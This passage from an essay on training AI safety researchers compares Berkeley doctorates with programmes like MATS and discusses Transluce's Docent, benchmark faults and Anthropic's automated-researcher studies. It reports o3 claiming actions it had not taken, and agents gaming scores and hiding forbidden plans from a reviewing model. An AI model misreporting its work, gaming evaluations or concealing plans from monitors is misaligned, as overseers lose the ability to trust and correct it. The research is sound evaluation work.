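Companies also hire good students before they finish. Burns seems to have left without his degree. Pan wrote on his home page that he was working on safety at xAI while finishing his doctorate under Steinhardt. His thesis appears on Berkeley's 2026 list, so taking a job early doesn't always prevent a student from finishing. But it takes time the student could have spent on research at the university or helping newer students.

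Pan's case also shows that charitable funding can help train company staff. The Future of Life Institute supported his doctorate, and it now objects to fellows joining companies such as xAI. According to the institute's *Alexander Pan*, Pan was already trying to align models with human values shortly before he started at Berkeley. The institute may therefore have helped someone with the right motives gain skills that a company it distrusts now uses.

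The funder's money also paid for research. As a student, Pan worked on WMDP and on a method for describing a model's activations in words, and anyone can use both. A funder that cares about the published work has received much of what it paid for, wherever Pan goes next. One that wanted an independent researcher has more reason to be disappointed, though the records of the Princeton and Stanford groups suggest it should have expected this.

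The other common complaint is that universities lack the computing power to do useful work. This is true of some projects, such as Burns's experiments at OpenAI, which used models far beyond any academic budget. But Chen and colleagues' agents mostly worked on small public models, training each one for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip. At that rate, even 150 attempts would take only about 75 hours. Other groups can use the same code, which is public. Academic researchers are at a greater disadvantage when they study an unreleased model, because more computing power won't give them access to it.

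### Steinhardt's second organisation

Steinhardt launched Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, its chief scientist, and kept his post at Berkeley. The nonprofit builds tools that use AI to examine other AI systems. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, his 2023 fellowship at Berkeley was for similar work, building AI systems that help people understand other AI systems.

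One of its main tools is Docent, which uses a language model to search the logs of AI agents. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, running a program and then writing to a customer. A log records each step, including the agent's reasoning, and can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so people can't read many of them. Researchers can use Docent to look for a particular problem, such as missing software or an agent that cheated.

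In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Steinhardt, used Docent to check τ-Bench Airline, a well-known benchmark. In it, an agent plays a customer service worker who has to follow an airline's rules while dealing with a simulated customer. The researchers scored 13 agents by how often they would succeed at a task five times in a row. This is a demanding standard, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts would succeed five times in a row only about 59% of the time.

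The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and tasks that the better agents failed more often than the weaker ones. Language models then read the logs to judge whether the official answer was right, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had been told to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors.

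Without the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half the test, the agents' average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that they averaged under 2% on the faulty tasks. Removing the half of any test that almost nobody passes will nearly double the average, so the meaning of the rise depends on whether the tasks were faulty or just hard. The manual checks suggest they were faulty, and another team had independently found many of the same errors.

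The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. For example, customers who kept pushing for an exception were about four times as likely to get an improper refund, credit or upgrade from GPT-4 Turbo as from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An airline that chose between the two on scores alone could make an expensive mistake.

Transluce's founders argued in an open letter that companies can't be the main judges of their own systems' safety, and that outsiders should be able to inspect and improve the tools used to judge it. That explains why Transluce is separate from the AI companies, but a university group would be separate from them too. Princeton researchers led the study of agent logs, and they ran their tests on a system whose developers had spent about $40,000 on 21,730 earlier runs. That sum is about a year's stipend on one of the specialist fellowships that supported Berkeley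 students.

Transluce's spending plan suggests a more practical reason to leave the university. In its appeal to donors, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year, about 30 times the annual value of Steinhardt's first Open Philanthropy grant. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its research, including new engineers, ten times as much computing power and a team to maintain its infrastructure. Docent already had users at more than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they need someone to fix it when it breaks. A doctoral student who spent years maintaining software for other people would struggle to write a thesis about it.

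About 20% of Transluce's funding came from earned revenue, which it hopes to increase. If much of that income comes from AI companies, Transluce could find it harder to criticise them. So far it has been willing to publish unfavourable findings. When it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, it reported that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not.

The effect on teaching is harder to judge. Steinhardt has continued to work with students, and ML Anthology lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Jones and two others at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But a professor who has ten hours a week for individual meetings can give two hours each to five students, or to only two if a second job takes half that time. Universities also lost a possible supervisor when Carlini decided not to apply for a faculty post, because he preferred technical work to advising.

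Some of this teaching now happens outside universities. Steinhardt mentors MATS fellows through Transluce, and MATS lists more than two hours of individual meetings a week. A fellow may therefore get as much of his time each week as a doctoral student does, but for a few months instead of five years.

### A summer or five years

MATS also lists Hendrycks, of CAIS, and Carlini, of Anthropic, as mentors. A new researcher can therefore work with three of the people in this history without applying for a doctorate, if the mentors have places that season.

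| | Berkeley doctorate | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About five and a half years in EECS | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Support | $40,000 a year, tuition and $10,000 for costs on a specialist fellowship | $15,000, up to $12,000 of computing, housing and meals in summer 2026 |
| Selection | A professor must agree to advise the student; Open Philanthropy's fellowship took 10 of more than 380 applicants in 2020 | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 |
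| Numbers | Perhaps four students at a time on a grant like Steinhardt's | More than 500 researchers since late 2021 |
| Later work | Three to five of the eight students traced work on safety or evaluation | 75% of alumni from before 2026, by MATS's own count |

The short programme, MATS, costs much less per person than a doctorate. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant at Berkeley came to about $91,000 a year for each student, including some of the professors' time, or about $500,000 over a whole doctorate. The same $500,000 would cover the stipends and computing budgets of 18 MATS fellows in summer 2026, though fewer once housing and staff are included. MATS costs more per week, so it saves money only because it is shorter, and that depends on whether fellows arrive needing only a few months of help.

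According to what appears to be a working analysis of its summer 2026 admissions, MATS used a language model to screen out clearly weak applicants to its largely experimental research track. Research skill made up half the score for the rest, and applicants whose experience was only distantly related to the work lost 40% of that part. This is a sensible way to choose people who will be productive within 12 weeks, but it favours people whom someone else has already trained.

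Simplex, which MATS counts among its alumni's organisations, is an example. Its funder, Astera, interviewed the two founders about leaving academic careers. One of them, Adam Shai, had spent more than a decade in academic experimental neuroscience. Universities had paid for that experience, which MATS may then have redirected towards AI safety.

Fellows also go from the short programme into doctorates. Jiaxin Wen was a master's student at Tsinghua University in Beijing when he joined the summer 2024 cohort to study how AI systems can learn to deceive people, according to MATS's *Jiaxin Wen*. He then became a doctoral student at Berkeley and a co-author of Chen and colleagues' study. For him the programme was a step towards a doctorate, so it is misleading to treat the two as competitors.

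The job figures for MATS are impressive, but the fellows were strong candidates before they arrived. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count by Clay, covered 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He judged this quickly and without a formal definition, and he could count only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. He also estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, so short programmes send some people into capabilities work too, though apparently not many.

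In 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey about how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional contacts 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Together, the last three suggest that much of the benefit comes from helping employers notice people. That helps the fellow but adds less to the field if an equally good candidate loses the job as a result. The survey was voluntary and, according to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer.

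Nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Kidd, MATS's co-director, has argued that the realistic alternative for many applicants is to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. This is plausible for people without contacts, but less so for someone like Wen, who might well have found a doctoral place without MATS. Kidd also thinks an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

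### What automated researchers can already do

A doctorate is a better investment if the skills it teaches are still scarce when the student finishes. Two Anthropic projects from 2026 raise doubts about whether some of those skills will be. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents had outperformed human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem, which Burns had studied at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had recruited Burns to OpenAI, was a co-author.

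Chen and colleagues' August study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, used it to train a model and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked each method's code beforehand to prevent agents from training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

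As in Burns's experiments, the score was the share of a gap that a method closed, here the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another would give

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4,

or 40%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

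For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. All had published on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

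Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people never saw how their ideas had performed and couldn't revise them. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to include some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem with a small change. The agents could also work for two days without a break, but they would keep that advantage in ordinary use.

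One of Anthropic's figures makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports there that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

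The agents' methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, but the agents without one had still read the published research. The result is therefore evidence only that agents can manage without a person choosing their direction.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents tried to hide from the reviewer that a plan was forbidden. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents often described what they were doing in their reasoning, and later models may not do that.

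The larger limitation is that the agents had good tests to work towards. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure, and they changed the study's title, originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, to reflect this. A benchmark has to exist before an agent can improve its score on it, and Kirgis and colleagues' results show how easily a popular benchmark can be wrong. Deciding what to measure and noticing when a measurement has failed are close to what Hendrycks did with MMLU and Carlini did with other people's defences.

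If AI agents take over routine research, a doctorate will be less valuable for students who would spend it making small improvements to known methods, but it may be more valuable for those who learn to find new problems and can use cheap agents to test solutions. Beginners often learn by doing the routine work first, so professors would have to find another way to teach research judgement. Even judgement may become less scarce in the five years between admission and graduation.

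### Options for a department, a funder and a student

A department could offer doctoral students a fixed period of leave, perhaps two years, with a guaranteed place when they return. At present, a student who leaves for a good job can't be sure of getting back in. Pan's thesis is evidence that a student can finish while working for a company. To guarantee places, the department would have to keep money and an adviser available for people who might never come back.

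It could also give a second adviser to any student whose professor runs an outside organisation. Co-advising is already common at Berkeley, so this would not be a large change. First-year students could learn to check evaluations by reading agents' logs and looking for mistakes in an existing benchmark. They would probably find some, since half of τ-Bench Airline's tasks had faults, and they would practise a skill that automated research makes more important.

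The first three years of the doctorate may be a funder's best opportunity. Hendrycks and Burns both did important work in those years, and many students do not receive their best job offers until later. Funders also face less competition now, because one of the two specialist fellowships that supported these students seems to have ended and the other is paused. A funder that does not want to train staff for companies could ask an employer that hires students before they finish to pay for the rest of their degrees.

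Software like Docent needs a different kind of grant, one that covers engineers and maintenance. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking has proposed nonprofits that would last five to seven years and each build one tool or dataset for other scientists. A time limit would let a funder stop funding a project without appearing to punish failure, though users would need to know who would maintain the tool afterwards.

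A funder could also pay someone outside MATS to estimate the programme's effect. About 600 applicants reached the final stage of its experimental track in summer 2026, and MATS made only about 120 offers across all its tracks, so hundreds of people must have come fairly close to an offer. Following them and the successful applicants for several years would cost little compared with a single doctorate, and would give a much better estimate than surveying only the programme's alumni.

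A prospective student who is unsure about research could try a short programme first, as Wen did. MATS accepted only about one applicant in 18 in summer 2026, so it is worth applying to others too. The Astra Fellowship, for example, funds people for six months. Evans, who directs a research group in Berkeley, expects to hire some Astra fellows permanently. A student who already has a doctoral offer shouldn't turn it down for the chance of a place on a short programme.

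A doctorate makes most sense for someone whose problem will take years and has no good benchmark yet. Before accepting an offer, the student should ask how often the adviser meets each student and what other jobs the adviser has. The student can also ask current students whether anyone has left for a company and come back, since the written rules leave much of the decision to allow this to individual professors.
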